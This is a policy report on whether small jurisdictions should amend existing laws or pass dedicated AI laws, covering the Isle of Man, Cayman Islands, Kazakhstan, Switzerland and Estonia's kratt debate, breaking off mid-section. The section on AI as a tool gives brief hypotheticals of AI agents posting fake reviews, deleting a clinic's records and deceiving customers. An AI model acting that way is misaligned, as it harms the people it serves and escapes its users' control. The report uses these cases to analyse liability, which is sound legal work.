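# Amending existing laws or passing a dedicated AI law: the choice in smaller jurisdictions

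## The choice and the places that face it

Governments that want to control how people and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) can do so in two ways. They can extend existing laws on contracts, negligence, personal data or crime to cover AI through interpretation, official guidance, sector rules or amendment, which lawyers call retrofitting. Or they can pass a dedicated AI law with its own definitions, duties or institutions, as the European Union did in 2024 with its AI Act. Smaller countries, island territories and small federal states face the same choice with few officials and little influence over the companies that build the technology.

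The Isle of Man and Kazakhstan have taken different approaches. On the Isle of Man, a self-governing British Crown dependency in the Irish Sea, the Speaker of the elected chamber asked the government in early 2026 which legislation governs AI safety and who enforces it. A reply was due by 12 March (Morrey, *AI Oversight Questioned*). Tim Johnston, then Enterprise Minister, answered that the island has no AI-specific legislation and uses its criminal, online-safety and data-protection laws (Morrey, *Island Has No Dedicated AI Law*). Kazakhstan's president signed a law on AI on 17 November 2025. The accounting firm EY (2025) gave its starting date as 18 January 2026, and Tengrinews' *New law comes into force in Kazakhstan* confirms that it took effect.

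The two positions are closer than they look. The Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) bans some uses of AI and puts duties on the owners of AI systems, but Article 24 leaves compensation for damage to the ordinary Civil Code. The Manx (Isle of Man) position may also change. The previous Chief Minister said in 2025 that his administration, which has since left office, had no plans to adopt elements of the EU's Act (Manx.News, *Island Won't Adopt EU AI Act*). The new administration will publish specific measures in January 2027, according to *Government reveals its priorities for the next five years* (Jones, 2026). The new Enterprise Minister, Robert Cowell, wants to "raise the bar" on how the department monitors, measures and approaches key areas of its work (Morton, 2026, *Isle of Man Government announces shake-up of responsibilities across two departments*).

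### What makes a jurisdiction small

For AI law, a smaller jurisdiction is a country, territory or federal state whose market and civil service are too small to set terms for large AI companies or to staff many specialist regulators. Population is only a rough guide. Manx Radio's *Isle of Man population edges upward to 84,975 as migration drives growth* gives the island's population for early 2025. The Cayman Islands Economics and Statistics Office estimates that the Cayman Islands, a British territory in the Caribbean with a large financial industry, had 90,577 people in late 2025. Kazakhstan has 20,499,822 people, according to its Bureau of National Statistics, about 240 times as many as the Isle of Man. It is at the upper edge of the group because it has a central ministry in charge of AI and a state AI platform, but a global developer would be unlikely to redesign its product for the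 Kazakh market.

Small jurisdictions are as exposed to AI as large ones but have less capacity to respond. In *When the framework doesn't fit*, Deasey-Weinstein, who leads the AI strand of the Cayman Islands government's digital taskforce, describes this problem in the territory. Residents use the same platforms and automated decision systems as people in London or New York, and local firms process financial transactions of global significance. But the territory has a small civil service and no dedicated AI regulator.

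Small places also buy most of their AI from abroad. AI law usually separates the provider, who develops or supplies a system, from the deployer, who uses it in its own work. In Douglas or George Town, the deployer is a local bank, hospital or ministry that an official can visit, while the provider is probably a company in another country with no local staff or assets. A duty on deployers is therefore much easier to enforce than a duty on providers, even when the provider caused the fault. Small states also have little say in the international rules that providers follow. Deasey-Weinstein cites a 2024 United Nations report that found 118 countries absent from all seven of the main AI governance initiatives outside the UN.

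Small states within federations, such as Colorado, belong in the same group because they have their own legislatures and courts and can pass AI laws, but have little power to make a national or global company change course. The federal government can also limit what they do. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and has since replaced it with a narrower act on automated decision-making that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Massey and Ferrier (2026), in *AI Regulation*, report that the company xAI challenged the 2024 law and that the US Department of Justice intervened, the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law.

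This report uses large countries only for comparison. They have more staff and more bargaining power, so their experience is a poor guide for smaller jurisdictions. But size alone does not determine the choice. Massey and Ferrier, writing in July 2026, found no general AI statute in the United Kingdom, Australia or Canada, while much smaller Kazakhstan has one.

### Who can change which rule

A statute is a law that a legislature passes, and as a rule only the legislature can amend it. Some small jurisdictions also need outside consent. A bill from the Manx parliament, Tynwald, becomes law only with Royal Assent. The island's legislation on Data Asset Foundations, a legal vehicle for holding data, had received Royal Assent by early June 2026, according to Isle of Man Today. The EU uses "regulation" for statutes that apply directly in every member state. The AI Act is one of these, and no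 national parliament can amend it.

Secondary regulation consists of detailed rules that a minister or agency makes under a power granted by statute. The minister or agency can replace those rules without a new statute, as long as it stays within that power. How much this matters depends on what the legislature has delegated. Under Article 13 of Kazakhstan's law, the ministry approves the criteria for deciding which information technology counts as an AI system, so it can widen or narrow the reach of the whole law without returning to parliament.

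A code of practice describes how to meet a legal duty. A regulator or an industry body writes it, and its force depends on the statute behind it. In Australia, according to the AI Policy Observatory's *all country summaries*, industry codes under the Online Safety Act are enforceable, but the AI Safety Standard of 2024 is voluntary.

Guidance, in which a regulator explains how it reads existing law, is weaker still. The regulator can rewrite it at any time, and a court is free to read the law differently. Hong Kong's Privacy Commissioner has issued voluntary guidance on AI based on the territory's privacy ordinance. Ignoring the guidance is not itself a breach, but a company that does so may well be breaking the ordinance. Governments can also bind their own staff through internal policy, without legislation. The Cayman civil service drew up such a policy in early 2026. It bars departments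 from buying, piloting or deploying an AI system without a review of its security, legality and data protection.

### AI systems, agents and frontier models

A dedicated AI law has to define AI, which the law of negligence does not need to do. The EU's definition is in Article 3 of the AI Act, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act's current text. In substance, an AI system is a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A payroll program that only follows rules its programmers wrote out in full does not infer in this sense, so it is not an AI system, however much harm a mistake in it does.

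Kazakhstan's law uses a different test, treating AI as the ability to imitate human cognitive functions with results comparable or superior to those of human intellectual work. It defines an AI system as information technology that runs on one or more AI models, and a model, in the unofficial English translation, as software "developed to perform specialized tasks" that can adapt and learn from experience. Read literally, this fits poorly with the general-purpose chatbots that most people now mean by AI, which are not specialised and often do not learn from use once released. The ministry may be able to resolve this in practice through its power over the classification criteria.

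An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps and acts on other systems with little human direction, for example by comparing suppliers, placing an order and paying for it. The law barely addresses agents so far. The European Commission describes its regulatory thinking on agents as preliminary and has sought outside help with evaluating their safety and security. Singapore's government launched a governance framework for agents in early 2026, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026). The Kazakh statute does not define agents but does grade AI systems by autonomy. Its highest grade covers systems whose decisions no person can correct or cancel. An agent that its user can stop would seem to fall into the middle grade, even if the user never monitors it.

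A frontier model is a general-purpose model, one able to do a wide range of tasks, at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Which models qualify therefore changes as capabilities advance, and legislators use different labels for them. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page refers to the most advanced general-purpose models and the "systemic risks" they could pose. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act puts duties on developers of the largest such models, and British ministers have promised a law for the few companies that build the most powerful ones. All three approaches target a small number of companies, nearly all of them outside the jurisdictions considered here.

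### The range of responses

A government can leave its laws unchanged and let the courts apply them to AI. This works best where the rules are technology-neutral, meaning they describe conduct or harm without naming the technology used. A rule against fraud, for example, applies whether the fraudster wrote the message or had a chatbot write it. Regulators can add guidance, as New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner has done on AI and automated decisions. Where courts and regulators cannot interpret existing law to cover a problem, the legislature can amend a statute. Australia amended its privacy law, and from 10 December 2026 organisations there must disclose in their privacy policies certain uses of personal information in automated decisions.

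Besides retrofitting existing laws, a jurisdiction can pass a framework law, a dedicated AI law that sets principles and gives tasks to government but puts few or no duties on companies. The term can be confusing because it has a second meaning. When Australia consulted in 2024 on ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, it offered three ways to enact them: adapting existing regulatory regimes, passing framework legislation with matching amendments to other statutes, or passing one AI act for the whole economy. Framework legislation in this second sense would have imposed real duties through the amended statutes. The government adopted none of the three options, and the National AI Plan it published in December 2025 relies on existing law.

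A dedicated law with binding duties goes further and tells providers or deployers what they must do. It can cover the whole economy, as in Kazakhstan, or one kind of use, as in Colorado. An EU act already applies to the bloc's member states, so their own choices are mostly about who enforces it and how. Some territories can also use a neighbour's statute. The Isle of Man's Department for Home Affairs, for example, is considering whether the UK's Online Safety Act could extend to the island.

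Governments mix these responses and sometimes put off choosing. The Cayman Islands premier, André Ebanks, told parliament on 6 March 2026 that the territory had not yet decided between targeted amendments and an overarching AI act. Cayman Islands Parliament's *Parliamentary Question No. 83* (2026) records that he aims to have a draft legislative framework by the second quarter of 2027, with guidance under existing law in the meantime, and that separate proposals for health care are already under way. In late September Radio Cayman's *Tech Futures Week 2026 Brings Government, Industry and Community Together* (2026) announced focus groups on the safeguards people want. Whether to pass an AI act is a separate question from whether to create an AI regulator. Deasey-Weinstein calls a standalone regulator illogical at Cayman's scale, but existing bodies could enforce a new act just as they could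 an amended one.

### The EU AI Act in outline

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI by risk. It prohibits some practices, such as social scoring and manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. It classes AI as high-risk if it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device or lift, or is used for a listed purpose, such as recruitment, education or border control. Providers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, and must complete a conformity assessment before selling the system. Systems such as chatbots have a lighter duty, which is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The rest, which the European Commission describes as the vast majority of systems in use in the EU, face no new rules. General-purpose models have their own rules, which the Commission's AI Office enforces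 directly. The office can request documents, run evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Member states handle most other enforcement. Each must name a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that carry out conformity assessments, and a market surveillance authority, which checks systems already on sale. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the official list of national contact points had only eight of 27 entries in March 2026, seven months after the deadline. A July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

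Small EU members such as Estonia and Malta have to apply the whole EU AI Act. Kazakhstan has copied parts of it, and its bans on manipulation, on exploiting vulnerable people and on social scoring closely follow the European list. The Isle of Man declined to adopt the Act, and Deasey-Weinstein argues that it suits countries that already have dedicated regulators and assessment bodies. Staying out gives exporters only partial relief, because the Act also covers foreign companies that place AI systems on the EU market or whose systems' output is used there. In Massey and Ferrier's example, a New Zealand company with EU customers for its generative AI tool would probably count as a provider and have the same duties as a European one.

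### Where the main jurisdictions stand

| Jurisdiction | Route | Position in December 2026, or at the latest date known | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isle of Man | Existing law, with guidance in preparation | No AI law; government programme due January 2027 | Morrey; Jones |
| Cayman Islands | Existing law and guidance; choice still open | Draft framework planned by mid-2027 | Cayman Islands Parliament |
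| New Zealand | Existing law and guidance | No AI law (July 2026); Law Commission reviewing automated decisions by public bodies | Massey and Ferrier |
| Hong Kong | Existing law and voluntary guidance | No AI act (March 2026) | AI Policy Observatory |
| Israel | National policy and sector guidance | No comprehensive AI law (February 2026) | AI Policy Observatory |
| Singapore | Guidance on AI agents | Framework launched early 2026 | Stephenson Harwood |
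| Colorado | Dedicated law on automated decisions | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Massey and Ferrier |
| Kazakhstan | Dedicated law with binding duties | In force since January 2026 | Tengrinews |
| Small EU members | Supranational act | In force; high-risk duties start December 2027 | Massey and Ferrier |

The label in the second column is a poor guide to how well a place protects its people. Protection depends on whether the law leaves a coverage gap, meaning a harm for which it lacks a duty, a person who bears the duty, a remedy or an enforcer. It also depends on whether someone injured by an AI system can obtain compensation, and from whom. AI agents raise the question of who is bound by a contract when software accepted the terms, and frontier models raise the question of what a government serving 85,000 people can ask of a developer on another continent. Two other factors are enforcement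 capacity, which is the staff, expertise, money, legal powers and penalties an authority has to make a law effective, and how quickly legislators and regulators can revise a rule that has stopped working. Money alone does not secure either of these. According to Deasey-Weinstein, the EU set aside roughly a billion euros to implement and enforce the AI Act and still fell behind its own timetable.

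## How an existing law is extended to AI

An existing law can come to cover AI in four ways. A court or regulator can decide that the law's wording already applies to AI, an authority can publish guidance on how to comply, a regulator can rewrite the detailed rules for one sector, or the legislature can amend the statute. Methods that bind companies more firmly usually require more people to agree.

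### Interpretation by courts and regulators

Courts can apply an existing statute to AI without any change to its text. A judge decides whether the facts fit the statute's words, and that decision binds the parties and, if the court is senior enough, lower courts. In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that an AI system cannot be an "inventor" under the Patents Act 1977 because an inventor must be a natural person. Anyone who wants a different answer has to persuade Parliament to change the law. The 1977 Act extends to the Isle of Man, and in practice the ruling settled the point there too.

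Courts in small jurisdictions see few AI disputes and will often rely on foreign judgments like this one. Manx judges, for example, treat English decisions as persuasive but not binding. Borrowing case law costs a small jurisdiction almost nothing, but a court can do so only once someone brings a suitable dispute, which may be years after the harm.

Judges are also wary of stretching criminal statutes, because people should be able to know in advance what is a crime. Whether an existing offence extends to AI therefore depends largely on its wording. Since 1994, English law on indecent images of children has covered "pseudo-photographs", images that look like photographs, however they were made. Image generators did not exist then, but the definition covers their output without amendment.

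The Manx government relies on its own criminal law in a similar way. Morrey reports that Tim Johnston, answering the Speaker, listed the Sexual Offences and Obscene Publications Act 2021 first among the laws that apply to AI. The Act makes AI-generated indecent images of children a crime, along with intimate images of adults without their consent. Johnston added that laws on harassment, stalking, threats and online abuse may apply. The police and prosecutors can enforce these laws only against someone they can identify and bring before a Manx court.

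Regulators also interpret statutes. The Isle of Man's Information Commissioner has confirmed that AI systems that process personal data fall under Manx data-protection law, including its rules on transparency, data minimisation and impact assessments. This did not require a vote in Tynwald, the island's parliament. A Manx bank that uses AI to sort loan applicants must therefore tell them so, give the system no more personal data than the task requires and, if the use is high-risk, assess the dangers to applicants beforehand. Because the island applies the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an applicant can also ask for a human to review a significant decision that software made alone.

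Companies can contest the commissioner's interpretation in court, but in practice most follow it because the commissioner decides whom to investigate. The interpretation covers only the processing of personal data. An AI system that miscalculates the load on a footbridge may injure people without processing any information about them, in which case data-protection law does not apply.

### Official guidance

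Guidance does not bind anyone by itself, but it can affect how a case turns out. A regulator that has told companies a practice is acceptable will find it hard to punish them for it. A court deciding whether a firm was negligent may treat published guidance as evidence of what a careful firm would have done.

On 28 October 2026, Switzerland published a guide to help associations and businesses write their own voluntary AI codes of conduct, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The guide offers ready-made text at three levels of detail and suggests a process for agreeing on a code. Ignoring the guide is legal, but a company that adopts a code and then disregards it takes more of a risk, because customers may be able to argue that its public promise misled them.

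Broadly worded laws depend most on guidance. Brent Homan, the data protection commissioner of Guernsey, a self-governing island in the English Channel, describes the local statute as flexible and risk-based. It leaves organisations to choose safeguards that suit the amount and sensitivity of the data they hold. In Guernsey Press' *ODPA would back ‘sensible’ data protection law reforms* (2026), Homan says that his office concentrates on guidance, outreach and informal contact, with enforcement as a last resort. This kind of law can easily be applied to AI, because the safeguards appropriate for a chatbot can differ from those for paper files. But a small firm can learn very little from the law about which safeguards are appropriate until the regulator explains.

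When a regulator applies an existing law to AI, the law's existing problems carry over. Guernsey's data protection law is nearly ten years old, and two government committees have said they are overwhelmed by requests from people to see their own data. Heidi Soulsby, a former senior politician on the island, argues that the law takes no account of cost relative to risk. If AI tools lead organisations to keep more records about more people, the burden of answering these requests will grow.

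The Isle of Man's National AI Office is building an AI Regulatory Guidance Hub to collect the island's guidance in one place for businesses, public bodies and citizens. The office is still consolidating the government's existing policies and standards and, according to Morrey, has not yet brought in outside experts on AI safety. The hub will create no new duties, but it could help a shop owner or a hospital manager find existing ones.

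### Changes to a sector rulebook

Regulators of banks, medicines or aviation write detailed, binding rules for the firms they license, and a firm that breaks them can be fined or lose its licence. This gives a small jurisdiction some control over AI from abroad, since its regulator can tell a local bank what to check before using a foreign company's product.

In June 2026, the Guernsey Financial Services Commission revised its handbook on countering financial crime, which combines binding rules with guidance on how to meet them. Guernsey Press' *GFSC updates handbook on ‘responsible use of tech’* (2026) reports that the new text confirms that firms can use secure digital signatures and electronic identity checks in place of paper ones. It also sets out what the commission expects of firms that use technology to take on clients, monitor activity and keep records. The handbook already allowed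 such tools, and one local company had been using them since the 2018 edition. The commission says it wanted to remove uncertainty and encourage investment.

None of the reported changes is specifically about AI, though some could affect it. For example, a bank that uses machine-learning software to flag suspicious payments would have to meet the same standard as with human staff. But the changes mainly confirm that electronic methods can be as good as paper, much as electronic-transactions laws did for contracts. They do not address other problems that customers face when a bank uses AI, though a rulebook could. The software may reject a genuine passport or flag people from one country far more often than others, and customers will want to know who checks for such errors and how to appeal.

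A sector regulator's rulebook also applies only to the firms it licenses. A landlord who screens tenants with AI, or a shop that ranks job applicants with it, often has no sector regulator. To review its sector rules, Switzerland surveyed all its federal agencies on their current and planned AI measures in fields such as transport, energy, health and the media. The Federal Office of Communications published the results alongside its guide.

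### Amending a statute: data assets on the Isle of Man

Only a legislature can create a new kind of property, and Tynwald, the Isle of Man's parliament, did so in 2026 by amending the Foundations Act 2011. Channel Eye's *Isle of Man passes world-first legislation to establish data as an asset* (2026) reported on 2 April that the Foundations (Amendment) Bill had passed. *Isle of Man launches first data asset law framework* (Bacudo, 2026) reported that the Bill had received Royal Assent by 22 May.

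A foundation is a legal person that, like a company, can own assets and sue or be sued in its own name, but it has no shareholders. Its founder sets it up to benefit certain people, to carry out a purpose or both, and a council manages its assets to meet these objects. The Isle of Man Government's *Foundations* lists the controls on foundations. Council members must act honestly and in the foundation's best interests, and every foundation needs a registered agent with a financial-services licence. A foundation with a non-charitable purpose must also have an enforcer, who holds the council to account. A foundation may not trade commercially unless the trading is incidental to its objects.

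The amendment lets a foundation hold data as property. This was difficult before, because the common law traditionally recognises two kinds of personal property, physical things and rights enforceable in court, such as a debt, and a dataset is neither. Its holder can keep it secret or license it by contract, but cannot easily own it in a way that binds people outside the contract or reassures a lender.

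*Data Asset Foundation Regime* (Strandskov, 2026), the government's White Paper on the Bill, explains how a dataset becomes property. Its holder signs a dedication instrument, which transfers stated rights in the data to the foundation. The foundation's council then applies to the Data Asset Registrar, an official whom the Department for Enterprise appoints. If the application is in order, the Registrar enters the dataset as a provisional data asset, which gives the foundation no property right yet. An independent assurance provider must then certify that the asset meets the government's data governance framework. Once it is certified, the Registrar records it as fully registered, and section 80(4) of the Bill gives the foundation a personal property right in it. If the foundation misses the deadline, the provisional registration is void.

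The register holds a description of each dataset, not the data itself. Each entry lists who holds the asset, its classification, any licences or charges over it, and whether its accreditation is current. The Registrar does not check that the data is accurate. The entry creates the property right, which ends if the Registrar removes the entry. The right covers only the registered, curated version of the data, so a competitor that gathers the same facts independently can register its own dataset and hold an equally valid right.

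The EDM Council, a trade association for data management, has suggested health data as one use of the scheme. A hospital might dedicate a set of anonymised patient records to a foundation, and the foundation's council would license them to research groups. The register would show the licences, and a data enforcer could order a stop if the foundation's council departed from its duties. If the accreditation lapsed, the foundation would keep its property right but could not use the records until it had fixed the problem.

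The register still needs its detailed regulations. The Isle of Man Department for Enterprise reports that the White Paper consultation drew 12 responses through the website and a separate one from the Information Commissioner's Office. Its *Data Asset Register and Data Asset Registrar White Paper Consultation* (2026) records broad support, along with requests for clearer classification criteria, practical guidance and information on costs. According to its *Proposed Fee Framework for the Data Asset Register*, the department was consulting on fees until 13 August, before finalising the fee regulations.

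The scheme applies to AI through the data that developers use to train models. Strandskov proposes that every registered dataset carry one of four labels: no AI use, internal analysis only, licensed training of outside models, or open to general-purpose training. A licence for outside training would have to state the type of model, the training method and the limits on what the model may produce. The Registrar would also issue certificates of origin, which developers could use to help meet the EU AI Act's duty to summarise their training data. These are recommendations for later regulations and guidance and are not in the Bill.

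Even if the government adopts all of them, the scheme will not address most AI risks. Nobody has to register a dataset, and a developer who trains a model on unregistered data has no obligations under the Act. The Act does not require anyone to test an AI system, warn its users or correct its mistakes. A patient harmed by a medical AI system gains no claim under it, even if the developer trained the system on a registered dataset. It also does not cover deepfakes, AI agents or frontier models.

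### Whom the data-asset law protects

This exposes the main weakness of governing AI by amendment. A government can change an old commercial statute, mention AI in the accompanying policy paper and appear to have regulated it without protecting anyone from harm. The Manx Act fits much of that description. Johnston called the data economy one of the island's most significant new economic opportunities, in Isle of Man Today's *Isle of Man Data Asset Foundations legislation receives Royal Assent*. According to Salmon (2026), in *Isle of Man makes data a legal asset class*, the scheme is for data-heavy businesses in finance, health care, telecommunications and digital platforms, and the government expects it to create work in valuation, licensing and assurance. The White Paper's six objectives include legal certainty, easier financing and attracting data-intensive companies. The closest to preventing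 harm is "responsible innovation", which means structured governance and assurance in proportion to the risk.

The Act offers some incidental protection, since the Registrar must refuse unlawfully collected data. The White Paper also recommends checks before anyone registers personal data, including a declared legal basis for using it and, for the most sensitive data, an impact assessment. People would keep their right to have their data erased, even from a registered asset. But nearly all of this repeats duties that data-protection law already imposes on every dataset, registered or not. The main addition is that an assurance provider and an enforcer would look at the data, but only for organisations that choose to join.

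Wright (2026), a local critic, objects to the scheme's timing in *The Missing Clutch*. In April 2026 Digital Isle of Man, the government agency behind the scheme, chose sixteen health-technology companies to work for ten weeks inside the island's health and care system. Later that month the agency argued that data-asset foundations were designed to prevent breaches like the one at UK Biobank, a large medical research database. Wright points out that the companies were already working under ordinary contracts while the new law was not in force. The gap was real, but smaller than Wright suggests, because data-protection law covered the patients' records throughout. Bringing the Act into force earlier would not have closed the gap, because the health service would first have had to choose to place its records in a foundation.

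A law with a commercial motive can still protect people. Guernsey's data-protection law serves trade because the EU treats the island's protection as adequate, which lets personal data flow there from member states without extra safeguards. Homan calls that status important for trade and investment. The same law gives residents enforceable rights against the organisations that hold their data. A better test than motive is whether an amendment closes a coverage gap by creating an enforceable duty that addresses a particular harm. The Manx Act of 2021 passes this test for sexual images, and the Isle of Man's data-protection law passes it for the misuse of personal data. The data-asset law does not pass it for any harm caused by an AI system.

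The EU's assessment of whether a small territory's data law gives adequate protection also limits how far the territory can amend that law. Homan warns that any jurisdiction considering changes must think about its adequacy status. The Isle of Man has held that status since 2004, and Strandskov recommends checking, before the new scheme starts, that a property right in data would not put it at risk.

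### Switzerland and the Council of Europe convention

Switzerland, a non-EU country of about nine million people, started from people's rights and is now working out which of its statutes need to change. On 12 February 2025 its government, the Federal Council, considered whether to continue only the work already under way in separate sectors, to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and amend Swiss law as far as the convention required, or to ratify the convention and also adopt rules equivalent to the EU AI Act.

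The Swiss Federal Council decided to ratify the convention without copying the EU Act. According to the Federal Office of Communications, the government plans to implement the convention through amendments that are as sector-specific as possible, with general rules only in central areas that affect fundamental rights, such as data protection. It plans to supplement these amendments with non-binding measures, including industry standards and voluntary commitments. Its stated aims are to strengthen Switzerland as a place for innovation, protect fundamental rights (including economic freedom), and increase public trust in AI.

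The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. It opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in September 2024, and Switzerland signed in March 2025. A state that ratifies it must make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In particular, it must:

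- uphold principles such as transparency, accountability, non-discrimination, privacy and reliability;
- give people whose rights an AI system seriously affects enough information to challenge its use, and a way to complain;
- see that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, where the context calls for it;
- require continuing assessment of risks, and consider whether some uses need a pause or a ban;
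- set up independent oversight and report to the other parties on what it has done.

National security activities fall outside these obligations.

The convention's parties are states and its articles set goals for governments, so it does not bind companies directly. A state must apply the convention's rules to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, it must address the risks, either by applying the same rules or by taking other suitable measures. A state can therefore comply by passing a strict statute or by relying largely on older laws and guidance.

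Ratified treaties become part of Swiss law, and Swiss courts can apply a treaty article directly if it is precise enough to decide a case. Articles that require governments to adopt suitable measures are rarely precise enough. Customers unfairly turned away by a Zurich insurer's AI system will therefore need a Swiss statute to rely on. This matters most for discrimination, because Switzerland has no general statute against discrimination by private companies, and courts cannot create one by interpreting existing law.

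The Federal Office of Justice is drafting the bill with the communications office and the foreign ministry. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI* lists transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and supervision as its main areas, and the communications office's more recent account adds risk assessment. A bill with general rules in all five areas would look much like a dedicated AI law, even if it only amended other statutes. The scope of the bill's duties on private companies will show how far the Federal Council has kept to its sector-by-sector plan.

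The Chancellery's timetable scheduled the draft for public consultation by the end of 2026, but by 28 October the communications office was giving the date as spring 2027. After the consultation, the government must send a bill to parliament, and if parliament passes it, 50,000 voters can demand a referendum. The non-binding part of the plan has moved faster. The guide on codes of conduct and the survey of federal agencies are already public, so Swiss companies will have had guidance on AI for months before they see the draft duties.

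## The argument that no separate AI law is needed

Estonia, an EU member of about 1.4 million people, spent 2018 and 2019 working out how its laws should deal with AI. Its advisers concluded that it needed no general AI law, only changes to existing statutes. They reasoned that AI systems are human tools, that no system acts independently of people, that the issues are too varied for one act, and that the technology was too immature to regulate sensibly.

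### The debate over a kratt law

Estonians call an AI application a *kratt*, after a servant in their folklore whose master built it and had to keep an eye on it. Public debate about a "kratt law" began in 2017 and at first leaned towards a general statute. In 2018, *AI and the Kratt momentum*, an article from the state investment agency Invest in Estonia, reported that opinion favoured one law on liability for algorithms over separate rules for each sector. The most discussed idea was to give algorithms their own legal status, as companies have. The agency expected a bill in parliament by June 2019.

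In March 2018 Estonia's Government Office and economics ministry set up an expert group of officials, company representatives and academics. That October the Government Office put the legal analysis out to tender, and Tallinn University of Technology carried it out with a law firm between December 2018 and April 2019. Kerikmäe, Minn and Pärgmäe (2019) describe the work as participants in *Kuidas elada koos krattidega* ("How to live with kratts"). The team looked for problems in existing law, forecast future ones, and outlined possible legislation. It drew on interviews with companies and officials and on the law of similar countries.

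Estonia's AI Taskforce (2019), an expert group, reported in May 2019 that it saw no need for substantial changes to the basics of the legal system or for a "kratt act". It also rejected legal status for AI, arguing that this would create an illusion of certainty without settling who is liable. The cabinet adopted a national AI strategy on 25 July 2019, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020).

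The Justice Ministry, which had the task of drafting the amendments, proposed a separate act instead in August 2020. Its paper *Algoritmiliste süsteemide mõjude reguleerimise väljatöötamise kavatsus* (Justiitsministeerium, 2020) sets out the strongest Estonian objections to the 2019 position. The ministry planned to consult on a bill in the first half of 2021 and to have the act in force in 2022.

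### AI as a human tool

The taskforce's first reason for rejecting a kratt act was that AI systems are human tools and will remain so for the foreseeable future. They carry out tasks that people set and express people's intentions, directly or indirectly, even when given a great deal of apparent freedom. If that is right, everything an AI system does is ultimately a person's act, which existing law already covers.

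The difficulty is the word "indirectly". Estonia's AI Taskforce distinguishes AI from ordinary software, which follows its developer's orders, because an AI system has no strictly prescribed logic and finds its own solution through machine learning. A person who gives such a system a task therefore chooses the goal but often not the means. For example, a hotel owner might tell an AI system to fill empty rooms, and it might post fake guest reviews that the owner may not have wanted. If "indirect" intention covers whatever a system does in pursuit of its task, the premise is true by definition and does not help a judge decide whether the owner did anything wrong.

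The comparison of AI to a tool worked better for the systems the taskforce had in mind than it does for today's general-purpose models. The taskforce analysed only narrow AI, meaning applications that perform a specific function, because AI that could solve any task as a human would did not exist. Typical examples were a customer-service chatbot and a program that checks satellite images to see whether farmers have mown their meadows. Today's general-purpose models fall somewhere between these two categories. The same model can draft a contract, write software and answer a patient's questions, so its user may not know in advance what it will do or how well.

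### Systems that act independently

The taskforce's second reason was that there were no known "super agents", systems that operate independently and have intentions independent of any human. Kerikmäe and colleagues accept that such systems are possible in theory but say that they were impossible in 2019 and would remain so in the near future, so rules for them were unnecessary. Evidence from the time supported this view, as the taskforce reported that the 16 AI systems in use or on trial in Estonia's public sector in May 2019 only helped officials make decisions.

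As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. During such tasks, an agent may read files, run programs and send messages without its user seeing most of the steps. Agents therefore operate independently in an ordinary commercial sense, which meets half of the taskforce's definition. Independent intention, the other half, is harder to establish, and a person or company still starts the agent and gives it a goal. The premise may still be true if read literally.

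The premise that a separate law is needed only once AI has a will of its own is weak, mainly because harm does not depend on whether a system has one. An agent that deletes a clinic's records while tidying its storage does the same damage either way. What matters is whether anyone could have noticed and stopped it in time, which becomes less likely as agents work for longer without supervision. A government that waits for AI with its own intentions before legislating could therefore allow a great deal of avoidable harm.

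Kerikmäe and colleagues use "superkratt" for fully independent agents and also for systems that directly affect human life and health, such as medical ones. They recommend working out which systems belong in the latter group, so that courts could hold those responsible liable without proof of fault. Their test of danger is more useful because a court can assess danger without deciding whether software has intentions.

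### Why the user can be responsible anyway

The taskforce's main legal proposal was to attribute what an AI system does to whoever uses it. If a public authority uses the system to exercise its powers, the system's actions count as the authority's, and the state cannot escape liability by blaming the developer or faulty data. In private dealings, the system's actions would count as those of the person or company using it. For private users, Kerikmäe and colleagues say only that such a general rule is worth considering.

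This proposal does not depend on AI being a mere tool. Employers are commonly liable for what their employees do at work, even though employees have their own intentions and sometimes ignore instructions. Dog owners can be liable for bites they did everything they could to prevent. The usual justification is that the employer or owner chose to take on the risk, benefits from it, and is well placed to limit it or insure against it. Estonia's AI Taskforce similarly says that those who benefit from self-learning software should bear the risk of its errors, even if the system is unpredictable.

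If AI were only a tool, as the taskforce describes it, the proposed rule would be unnecessary. The law already treats a blow with a hammer as the act of the person who swings it, without needing a statute. A special rule is useful because an AI system can do things that its user did not choose. More capable agents therefore strengthen the case for the rule, even though they make the taskforce's description of AI less accurate.

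Attribution has limits, whatever its justification, because the responsible user may be unable to explain or correct the system. Justiitsministeerium cites a case from Houston, Texas, where the school authority used an algorithm in ending teachers' contracts. In court the authority could not explain how the algorithm worked and said the technology was outside its possession and control. A rule of attribution would have made the authority answer for the decision, but it would not have helped the teachers find out why they lost their jobs. The same problem is likely in a small jurisdiction whose hospitals and banks buy their systems from abroad.

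Most serious offences require intent or at least carelessness, so attributing an AI system's act to a person is not enough to convict them. Under Estonian law, a person can commit a crime by using someone else as an instrument, but the instrument has to be a person. The taskforce wanted to extend this to AI systems. The change would cover a fraudster who uses an AI agent to deceive pensioners. It would not help where an agent deceives customers without anyone intending it, since attributing the act to a person does not show that the person meant it. For companies, the taskforce proposed attributing the act both to the company and to the manager or representative with the most immediate control over the system. A court would still have to ask what the manager knew, or it could convict someone for an act they neither ordered nor foresaw.

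### Too many issues for one act

Nyman-Metcalf, a law professor who belonged to the working group behind the university study, writes in *The Legal Systems Selected for Comparison* that another reason for the study's advice against a comprehensive law was that the issues were too varied.

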